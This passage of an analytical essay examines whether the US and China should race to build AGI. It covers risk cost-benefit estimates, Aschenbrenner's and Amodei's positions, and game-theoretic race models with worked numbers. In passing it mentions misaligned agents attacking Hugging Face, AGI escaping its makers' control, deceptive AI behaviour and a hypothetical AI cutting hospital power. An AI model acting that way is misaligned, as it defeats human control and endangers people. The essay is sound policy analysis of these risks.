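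The size of the risk is much less certain. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 1% per decade, and Jones also uses 1% as his starting point. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would then remove a tenth of one decade's risk. But both figures come from judgement, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative they use. If the real risk were 0.01%, restraint could not reduce it by 0.1 points.

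Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figure for AI with his estimates of 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together, the three estimates imply at least a 17% chance over a century, or about 1.85% per decade, of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more. They calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending on prevention, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

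Jones reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of a person who cares only about their own life. The best share of income to spend on reducing the risk, *s*, satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

"Effectiveness" is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious inputs are an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 years, which give a best share of about 1.8% of income. In his fuller calculation, which assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of a 1% risk, the best share is 15.8% of GDP. The average over many combinations of assumptions is above 8%. The best share can be zero if the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

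These results support the value of reducing the risk more than they support restraint. Jones assumes that AI development will continue and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A state could follow his advice and still race. The $4.4 trillion is also only the benefit, before subtracting any costs. A policy that cost the United States 1% of GDP a year would cost that much in about 15 years, and a pause could cost much more if AGI would otherwise have brought rapid growth.

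A delay could lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Jones cites his own 2024 finding that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks from AI if it also reduced deaths from other causes. Someone with an incurable disease might prefer a faster and more dangerous programme. Tegmark would reply that tool AI could deliver the medical advances without AGI. If he is right, waiting for AGI would do people much less harm.

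The calculation also assumes that American restraint would lower the risk. If China built the same system at the same speed, the benefit could be close to zero. Restraint by both countries, or American restraint that made China less likely to race, would be easier to justify.

### Leaders and their citizens

The national benefit is large because it adds up the interests of 340 million people, but a few officials would make the decision. By the same measure, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $13,000 to a president personally. Winning the race could bring a president far more than that in power and reputation.

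Short terms of office make this worse. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, the chance of a global catastrophe from AI, pandemics or nuclear war during a four-year term is only about 0.7%. A president can take credit for an ambitious AI programme immediately, while most of the danger comes later. Leaders who stay in office longer have more reason to consider those dangers, but they may also have more to gain from an AI system that strengthens their hold on power.

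Shulman and Thornley note that leaders in nuclear crises often have selfish reasons to take risks and can behave irrationally under pressure. They also describe a "winner's curse", in which those who most underestimate a technology's dangers are the most likely to deploy it. Even if most leaders judged the danger correctly, a single leader who underestimated it could start the race.

The best reply appeals to leaders' self-interest. An AGI that escaped control would remove presidents and party secretaries from power along with everyone else. As Tegmark argues, it would threaten every existing centre of human power. A selfish leader who believed this would have a strong reason to hold back, but one who expected to keep control would lack that reason and might even welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a danger. Their argument about democracy is more persuasive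 to citizens than to the officials who would run the project.

Governments and the public sometimes accept large costs to avoid a risk of death. Jones points out that the United States lost about 4% of GDP in responding to Covid-19, a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. However, people cut back much of their economic activity voluntarily, and they could see deaths mounting from week to week, whereas an AI catastrophe might come without such warning.

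Katzke and Futerman accept that political will is a bigger obstacle to an agreement than technology. AI Frontiers recommends that American and Chinese officials and technical experts start by developing a shared understanding of the dangers. This could help restrain leaders who underestimate the risk, but it would have less effect on those who understand it and expect to gain personally from taking it.

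## The case that losing to a rival is the harm that counts

Some people who take the dangers of AGI seriously still want their own country to build it first. They think a hostile rival's victory could be about as bad as a catastrophe, and that a country needs to be well ahead before it can be careful without losing the race.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail," a section of *Situational Awareness*. A reading guide from Aalborg University describes him as a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team who later founded an AI investment fund.

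He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of what such progress could do is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had roughly the advantage that a 20- to 30-year lead in technology provides. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If technology advanced ten times faster than usual, a lead of two or three years could give a state the same advantage.

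Aschenbrenner thinks this would be enough to defeat even a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

He fears this power in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party mainly because its rule might then never end. Dictators have always had to worry about coups and uprisings, but robot soldiers and police could be perfectly obedient. He says his objection doesn't depend on Western values being better. He doesn't know which values are right, and wants societies to keep the ability to correct their mistakes. He also admits that he doesn't know what the party intends and that it might leave other countries alone.

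He considers a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more gained little. A state that secretly broke an agreement on AGI could gain a decisive advantage within months. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference.

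### Later versions and Amodei's slower frontier

In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the same message to oppose regulation and seek military work. As early as 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. The companies' interests are a good reason to check the argument's premises, though they don't make it wrong.

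According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that "every month counts" because the American lead was six to nine months.

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, shares the fear of a Chinese victory but wants the leading companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he thinks the misaligned agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

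Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others to act.

Competition with China limits how much he would slow development. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his rule that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead, because Chinese projects that kept going would then overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models from theft, and act against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a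 stronger model's answers. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he argued that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity and that the critical period would probably fall within those years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But unlike Aschenbrenner, who would negotiate after winning, he wants the United States to seek safety cooperation with China during the race, while keeping its export controls.

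### How a lead could pay for caution

On Aschenbrenner's view, a national lead helps to prevent a global harm because the leader can "cash in" part of it. A state two years ahead could stop for six months at a dangerous moment and still be 18 months ahead. It could also move much of its computing power from making AI stronger to making it safer. A state only two months ahead could do neither without risking defeat.

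The current lead is too short for the delay Amodei wants. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. By Amodei's rule, democracies acting on their own could delay for no longer than that, but he hopes for a year or two. Anthropic argued in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must stay ahead. According to HODL FM, the paper suggested that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and curbing distillation. A lead that long would cover the delay, although using all of it would leave the two sides level.

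The United States' usable lead may be larger than it looks. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies advance partly by learning from American models and copying methods that American companies have already tested. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, worth one or two years of progress, and argues that safety measures would cost too little to change the outcome. If these estimates are roughly right, the United States could be much more careful without losing its lead.

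A lead is also useful only if the country that holds it uses it to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Officials who think this way will always find a reason to postpone slowing down.

How the lead grows also matters. Chip controls slow China without speeding up the United States, so they can create time for safety work. If the United States instead pulls ahead by developing AI faster, it reaches the dangerous stage sooner and may use up the time it hoped to gain. Qian notes that some proposals for widening the gap include letting AI improve itself, the process Amodei most wants to slow.

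### A model of safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off between speed and caution mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

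The number *µ* measures how much skill matters. When it is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and the one that cuts the most corners is likely to win. When it is large, the most skilled team usually wins anyway.

| Result | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| Its own AI works | 1 |
| A rival's AI works | 1 − *e* |
| Any team's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". Compared with winning safely, a team loses *e* if a rival wins safely and loses 1 if there is a disaster. Enmity is therefore the national harm of defeat divided by the global harm of disaster.

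If enmity is 0, a team cares only about avoiding disaster, not about who wins, and when all the teams choose complete safety, none has a reason to change. If enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

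*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*.

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Each expects a payoff of 0.25, but would expect 0.5 if both were completely safe. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

Even teams with an enmity of 1 may take precautions, because the winner still wants its AI to work. If *µ* is 2 instead of 1, two such teams choose complete safety. But when skill hardly matters, teams with even mild enmity take almost no precautions.

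The paper also considers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. For *µ* = 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

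Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. But when skill and enmity are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With *µ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

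When each team knows only its own capability, some danger remains even if enmity is very close to 0. Weaker teams take fewer precautions, so if a strong team became more careful, the only effect might be that a more reckless team wins.

The version in which everyone's capability is known also shows when a lead buys safety. If the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by *Δ*, the leader chooses

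*s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

At that safety level, the runner-up would have to cut so many precautions to overtake the leader that winning would be worth no more to it than losing. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4 if enmity is 1, or 0.8 if enmity is 0.5. A leader can therefore become safer by widening its lead or reducing enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams.

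In the model, every team has the same level of enmity, but only the runner-up's enmity enters the calculation for the leader. The more the runner-up dreads the leader's victory, the more risk it will take to prevent that, and the less careful the leader can be.

The model leaves out choices open to real states. Teams can't refuse to build AI or attack one another, and one team always finishes. The model is therefore more useful for studying how carefully states would race than whether they would race at all.

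### How an American victory looks from China

Aschenbrenner's essay would give a Chinese reader good reason to fear an American lead. He predicts that the leader in superintelligence could destroy its rival's nuclear forces, and he would have the United States offer China a promise of noninterference only when China had no alternative. By then the United States would be so powerful that China could not hold it to the promise. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a preventive war is especially plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Aschenbrenner says the Chinese Communist Party might behave responsibly but refuses to depend on it, and China could reason the same way about the United States.

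Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, expressed this fear in a widely read blog post in September 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He worried that a few technology companies would hold most resources and that only a tiny minority would be able to use the best AI. He chose DeepSeek because it publishes its models for anyone to use.

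Liu objects to private control of AGI, so his objection would seem to apply to a Chinese monopoly as well. But he also feels trapped in the race. He wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same systems and end his career anyway. Readers on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist" or dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it.

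The state-backed newspaper Global Times attacked Amodei's September essay as a "Cold War playbook". As Laurie Chen reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, its editorial claimed that the essay's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. It added that excluding China from innovation would make a loss of control more likely worldwide. The day before the editorial, Trump had defended the American lead by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", a line that a Chinese official could quote as a reason for China to race.

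The editorial is as self-serving as the American companies' warnings about China. Still, it points to a drawback of Amodei's plan, since chip controls may increase China's enmity as well as the American lead. In the model, a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5 allow a safety level of 0.8. If new controls raised the lead to 0.6 and enmity to 1, safety would fall to 0.6. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real effect.

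China's leaders may not see AGI this way. Astral Codex Ten argues that they don't really believe in superintelligence and are willing to have models one or two years behind America's while they put weaker AI into robots, drones and weapons. If that is right, they have little reason yet to fear an American AGI, but American talk of winning could give them a reason. Transformer reports evidence that describing AI development as a race misrepresents China's priorities and has already damaged cooperation.

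### Whether AGI gives a decisive advantage

Iraq in 1991 is an imperfect comparison because it had no nuclear weapons. The coalition also had years to manufacture its weapons and train people to use them, while a state two years ahead in AI would still have to turn its inventions into working forces. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would automate the factories, and that the first superintelligent systems might be able to disable an enemy's military by hacking alone.

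Fearon, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, argues that even a state with enormous economic and conventional military superiority could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the loser of the race would be weaker but still independent, and enmity should be well below 1. Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger that winning the race would not remove.

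A slightly better model would also fall far short of giving a country world domination. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why people treat AI models as decisive and give so little weight to manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. China is strong in several of these.

An OpenAI paper on international security observes that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic changes have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. AGI would be extremely general, which supports the idea that it could greatly affect that balance. But an advantage from economic growth would normally take years to build, and rivals could use that time to copy it.

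How much a lead matters depends largely on how quickly AI improves itself. At the current pace, a lead of six or seven months gives the United States somewhat better models. If AI made research many times faster, the same lead could separate human-level AI from superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner expects. His forecasting record so far doesn't settle whether he is right. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, but neither group of forecasts tests his claim about military power.

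### Defeat, extinction and winning without control

A rival's victory would be as bad as extinction only if it were both terrible and permanent. Aschenbrenner's best argument for this is that AI could remove every threat that dictators have faced in the past. But most people in a defeated country would probably survive, and if the dictatorship were less secure than he fears, they or their descendants might outlive it.

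Enmity should also reflect the chance that the winner behaves tolerably. Suppose a Chinese victory has a 30% chance of leading to a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, and otherwise harms the United States a fifth as much as extinction would. Enmity is then 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.44. In the example above with two teams, *µ* = 1 and no information, both teams choose complete safety if enmity is 0.44, but the chance of disaster is 50% if enmity is 1. A government that treats defeat as equal to extinction could therefore create a large danger that it would avoid with a more moderate judgement. Leaders who would lose power in a defeat may be especially likely to exaggerate the harm of losing.

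In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that finishes first and causes a disaster gets a payoff of zero, as does everyone else. Bauschard asks why people who expect AI to outweigh every other source of power assume that the United States would still control it. The same question applies to China. The more likely AGI is to escape its makers, the less a government has to fear from a rival controlling it, and the more it has to fear from the rival losing control.

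Amodei answers that developers can make the danger very small if they are careful enough. He says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Aschenbrenner relies on a long lead to give developers time for that care, but Dubach thinks research on deceptive behaviour in AI has weakened his optimism about safety. If control is easy, the United States won't need a long lead for it, though it may still want one for protection against China. If control is nearly impossible, a lead is little use. The argument that a lead improves safety is strongest between these extremes, when an extra year of careful work would make a large difference and the leader would actually use the year for that work.

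## The case that a shared catastrophe deters no one

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models rival states racing to deploy AGI and finds that the size of the possible catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy it. Armstrong and colleagues' model is more hopeful. In it, teams are more careful when the disaster would be worse, because the greater danger lowers their enmity.

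The two models differ in what competitors can choose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can make their own AI safer by slowing down. In Tan's model, states decide only whether to go first or second, and the AGI is equally dangerous whichever state deploys it.

### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan considers two states that are both close to deploying AGI. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. An AGI that stays under control is worth *V*, and the follower gets a share *S* of that value. The chance of control is *π*. If control fails, each state loses *D*. The leader also pays a cost *I* to deploy. On average, the two states get:

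Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The follower pays nothing to deploy, but it suffers the same loss from a catastrophe, because staying out of the race doesn't protect it.

A state prefers to go first when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is in both payoffs, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*. As long as the follower's share is below half, leading is the better choice once *V* rises above this trigger:

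*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

The trigger doesn't contain *D*. Whether deployment is worthwhile in itself is a separate matter. The leader breaks even when its own payoff is zero, which happens when *V* equals:

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*)

This break-even value does rise with *D*. Tan calls the range between the trigger and the break-even value the "suicide region". A state in this region expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose even more if its rival goes first.

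Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the chance of control is 80% and deployment costs 10.

| Loss from catastrophe (*D*) | Trigger | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 2,512.5 |

If the AGI is worth 100 and the catastrophe would do 1,000 of harm to each state, the leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and the follower's is −200. Going first leaves a state 70 better off. If the harm would be 10,000, the leader's expected payoff is −1,930 and the follower's is −2,000, so going first still leaves a state 70 better off. Both states would get 0 if neither deployed.

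A larger catastrophe therefore makes deployment a worse mistake but no less likely. Tan's paper misstates the condition for a suicide region to exist. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) corrects this, showing that *D* must exceed *IS*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*)). When the winner takes everything, any chance of any catastrophe is enough for the region to exist.

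The chance of losing control affects the trigger only by making the prize less likely. If the chance of keeping control fell from 80% to 10%, the trigger would rise from 12.5 to 100. A government that thought control nearly impossible would hold back, as Tegmark expects, but it would do so because it had little to win.

The cancellation doesn't depend on Tan's assumption that a catastrophe would harm both states equally. Each state compares its own payoff from leading with its own payoff from following, and its own loss from a catastrophe is in both. A fragile state would therefore race as readily as a resilient one. The cancellation does depend on a catastrophe being equally likely whichever state deploys, and on one of them being about to deploy. Tan defends the second assumption by saying that he is describing a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe states that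 have yet to start one. *D* would matter again if both states could wait.

Tan may understate the pressure to race. He describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, but his formula gives it a zero share of the prize and no further loss. If defeat also meant a loss of *K* for the follower, the trigger would fall by *K*. In the example, a state that put this loss above 12.5 would want to go first even if the AGI were worth nothing to it.

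As real-world support, Tan notes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. His model could explain this, but officials may instead have disbelieved the warnings. The results are less uniform in a related model from Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In that model, a laggard holds back from a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Capable laggards with bitter enemies take the risk. If this is right, a shared danger could restrain some states, though perhaps not the United States and China, which matter most.

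### Why nuclear war comes out differently

Tan uses almost the same mathematics to explain why the fear of nuclear war can restrain a state. Suppose a state is considering a first strike. Let *π* now be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, and *D* the loss if it fails to. A state that doesn't strike survives, so its payoff from waiting is about 0. It will strike only if *V* is above:

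(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

This is the AGI break-even value with *S* = 0. With the same numbers as before, the state would strike only if victory were worth more than 262.5, or more than 2,512.5 if the loss from retaliation were ten times as large. Submarines and other weapons that survive a first strike deter the state further by lowering *π*, the strike's chance of success. If *π* were only 10% and failure cost 1,000, victory would have to be worth 9,100.

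The important change is that the payoff from waiting, which was −(1 − *π*)*D* for AGI, is now 0. According to Tan, the payoffs differ because a state that waits in the AGI race can't threaten to retaliate against a successful winner and can't escape the consequences if the winner fails.

But Tan also assumes that the nuclear state's rival is more willing to wait. Waiting is safe in a nuclear standoff only if the enemy waits too. A government that believed its enemy was about to launch missiles would no longer expect a payoff of 0 from doing nothing, and might strike first for the same reason that Tan's states deploy first. So the contrast comes only partly from the technology, and also from what each state expects its rival to do.

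### The saviour premium

So far, AGI has been equally dangerous in either state's hands. Tan also considers a state that thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it puts its own chance of keeping control at *π*<sub>self</sub> and its rival's at *π*<sub>rival</sub>, and the winner takes everything, going first is better than following by:

*π*<sub>self</sub>*V* − *I* + *D*(*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>)

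Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It represents the catastrophe the state expects to prevent by keeping a careless rival from going first. The premium grows with *D*, so a state that distrusts its rival's precautions will race harder the more it fears a catastrophe.

Very small differences are enough. The table shows the trigger for a state that gives itself an 80% chance of keeping control.

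| Rival's chance of keeping control | Trigger if *D* = 1,000 | Trigger if *D* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 79.5% | 6.25 | Below 0 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 137.5 | 1,262.5 |

A trigger below 0 means the state would deploy an AGI of no value to itself, only to stop its rival from deploying a slightly more dangerous one. The premium reverses if the state thinks its rival's AGI is safer. The state would then rather let the rival deploy first, and a worse catastrophe makes it more willing to wait.

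In practice, rivals tend to trust themselves. Tan notes that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each justified building advanced AI partly as a way to keep less responsible developers from leading. They can't all be the safest developer, but believing he is the safest is enough to give each of them this reason to build. Two governments could reason the same way, which would lead both to hurry.

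The formula also suggests that safety research can raise or lower the saviour premium, depending on who gets it. The premium would rise if the United States improved only its own methods of control, but would shrink towards zero if it gave the same methods to China and believed that China would use them.

Tan expects a limited AI disaster to change little, though some people hope it would frighten governments into cooperating. His example of such a "warning shot" is a system that cuts off power to hospitals while trying to balance an electricity grid. The disaster would raise estimates of *D*, but *D* doesn't affect the trigger. Among states that trust themselves more than their rivals, it would speed up the race.

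However, governments also learn from accidents how hard AI is to control, and the effect on a state's trigger depends on which side had the accident. Suppose a state rates both sides at 80% and *D* is 1,000. If it had an accident and cut its estimate of itself to 70%, its trigger would rise from 12.5 to about 157. If the accident happened in the rival's project and the state cut its estimate of the rival instead, the trigger would fall below zero.

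### Making the racer pay

Tan doubts that voluntary agreements to pause would work, because they leave the payoffs as they are. He would instead make deployment cost the leader something that it doesn't cost the follower. A state or company would have to put up money before deploying AGI, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and would lose it if the system proved unsafe. With *S* = 0 and a liability of *P*, the trigger becomes:

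(*I* + (1 − *π*)*P*) / *π*

The right liability, *P*, depends on whose losses it is meant to cover. In the example with *D* = 1,000, a liability of 1,000 raises the trigger from 12.5 to the leader's break-even value of 262.5. But that still leaves out the follower's loss. A planner who cared about both states would count the catastrophe twice and wait until the AGI was worth 512.5, which requires a liability of 2,000. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

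The two steps correct different problems. Moving from 262.5 to 512.5 corrects an ordinary externality, like the factory owner's smoke. Below 262.5, the leader also harms itself, but goes ahead because it expects the same harm if it waits.

A fine due only after human extinction would deter nobody, since nobody would be left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that the deployer forfeit a deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. But in his formula, the leader pays only when control fails. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 400 would have the same effect as a liability of 2,000 in the example, so his scheme may need less money than he thinks.

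Kapelko raises the main objection, that no authority above the United States and China could make them pay. Each government could impose liability on its own companies, but if only one did so, its own trigger would rise while its rival's stayed at 12.5. Tan himself accepts that a leader might consider the lost deposit a reasonable price for dominance, and that no state or company could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

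He replies that a smaller liability still helps. In the example, a liability of 100 triples the trigger to 37.5. Such a liability could also be large enough to cover accidents that civilisation would survive, and the certificates that prevented those accidents would also make the worst ones less likely.

Kapelko proposes a voluntary alternative in which an independent matchmaker would help AI companies share computing power, data and some discoveries. The matchmaker would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on safety research. Companies would join because the deals would be worth more to them than the fees. Since sharing would also speed up AI, the fee would have to be high enough to offset the added danger. Over time, the research would raise the chance of controlling AI until the suicide region disappeared.

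That could take a very long time. Under Kapelko's condition, the region never quite disappears if the winner takes everything. Even if the follower received a quarter of the prize, the chance of control in the example would have to reach 99.5% before the region disappeared. Kapelko also shows that if too much of the funded research made AI more capable, no amount of extra matchmaking would let safety catch up. The two governments would also have to let American and Chinese companies work together, which would require some of the trust that the scheme is supposed to do without.

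### Sharing the prize

Another way to raise the trigger is to make losing less costly. Tan suggests a treaty based on the "windfall clause", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues under which whoever profits from advanced AI would share the gains. Deployment would wait until it benefited the two states together if the follower's share were at least:

(1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)

With *D* = 1,000, this is 200/410, or 48.8%. With *D* = 10,000, it is 49.9%. The required share never reaches half but is close to half whenever the expected loss is much larger than the cost of deployment.

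Smaller shares have surprisingly little effect. Giving the follower 25% raises the trigger only from 12.5 to 25, and 40% raises it to 62.5. Most of the increase comes in the last few percentage points before 50%. At exactly 50%, following is always better, because the leader bears the burden of deploying and gets no more than its rival. Each state might then wait for the other to go first. Tan would welcome some excess caution, since a delay does much less harm than a catastrophe.

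The winner seems to have little reason to comply, because the treaty would require it to hand over nearly half its gains just when it had become powerful enough to refuse. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the peaceful benefits with China has the same weakness. And much of what the two governments want from AGI is military superiority, which they can't divide, because neither would be superior if they had equal shares.

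Paying the laggard during the race may not work either. Stafford and Trager model a leader that pays a laggard to stop its research. The leader continues its own research, and its advantage grows until the laggard is too far behind to threaten it and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing again shortly before the payments stopped. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying even earlier, and the arrangement can collapse before it begins. A single large payment at the start doesn't solve the problem, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

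Such payments can still work when discoveries are rare. The laggard then expects to receive money for a long time before the gap becomes too wide, and may prefer that to racing.

Better monitoring would also help, up to a point. If a leader could see that its rival was years from deploying AGI, it could wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself. But Tan warns that if a laggard saw its rival about to deploy, it might rush out an unfinished system of its own. He therefore thinks monitoring needs to be paired with prize-sharing, so that the laggard has less to fear from coming second.

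### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager study these payments in *The IAEA Solution*, which is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build bombs. Stafford and Trager ask whether an AI leader could make a similar bargain with a laggard.

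In their model, states accumulate ordinary AI knowledge, and any new discovery might produce transformative AI. Research can also cause accidents that harm both sides. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

If the leader shares its technology, the laggard benefits without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to fear being overtaken. Both face fewer accidents because only one is experimenting. Since the laggard never falls further behind, it can still threaten to race if the leader stops sharing. A deal to share technology can therefore hold even when a promise of money would not.

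Whether the bargain works depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard would rather try to win, and if the leader is three or more ahead, it no longer feels threatened enough to share anything. They call this the "Goldilocks effect". ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind, but nobody knows how to convert months into the model's discoveries, so we can't tell whether the real gap is the right size.

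A greater fear of losing can make this bargain easier. In the same example, the harm to a state from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning. When Stafford and Trager reduce that harm to a quarter of its original size, the leader won't share, whatever the gap, because it no longer fears being overtaken enough to do so.

The bargain can hold without perfect monitoring. For some parameter values, it holds even if the laggard could do research in secret, because the research would cost money and an accident would expose it. It can also hold if the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, as long as the leader hands over something on a fixed schedule. But this second arrangement may collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has discovered nothing from one that is cheating.

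The usual objection to sharing technology is that it helps the recipient build what it promised not to build. Some studies have found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager reply that countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start weapons programmes, and that the prospect of assistance persuaded some of them to join. The worry is greater for AI because there may be no clear line between ordinary systems and the research that leads to AGI.

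The bargain also restrains only one side. The leader keeps working towards transformative AI and is certain to get there first. China would have to accept an American victory in return for older American technology, and the deal would not require the United States to spend the extra time on safety.

### Threatening sabotage

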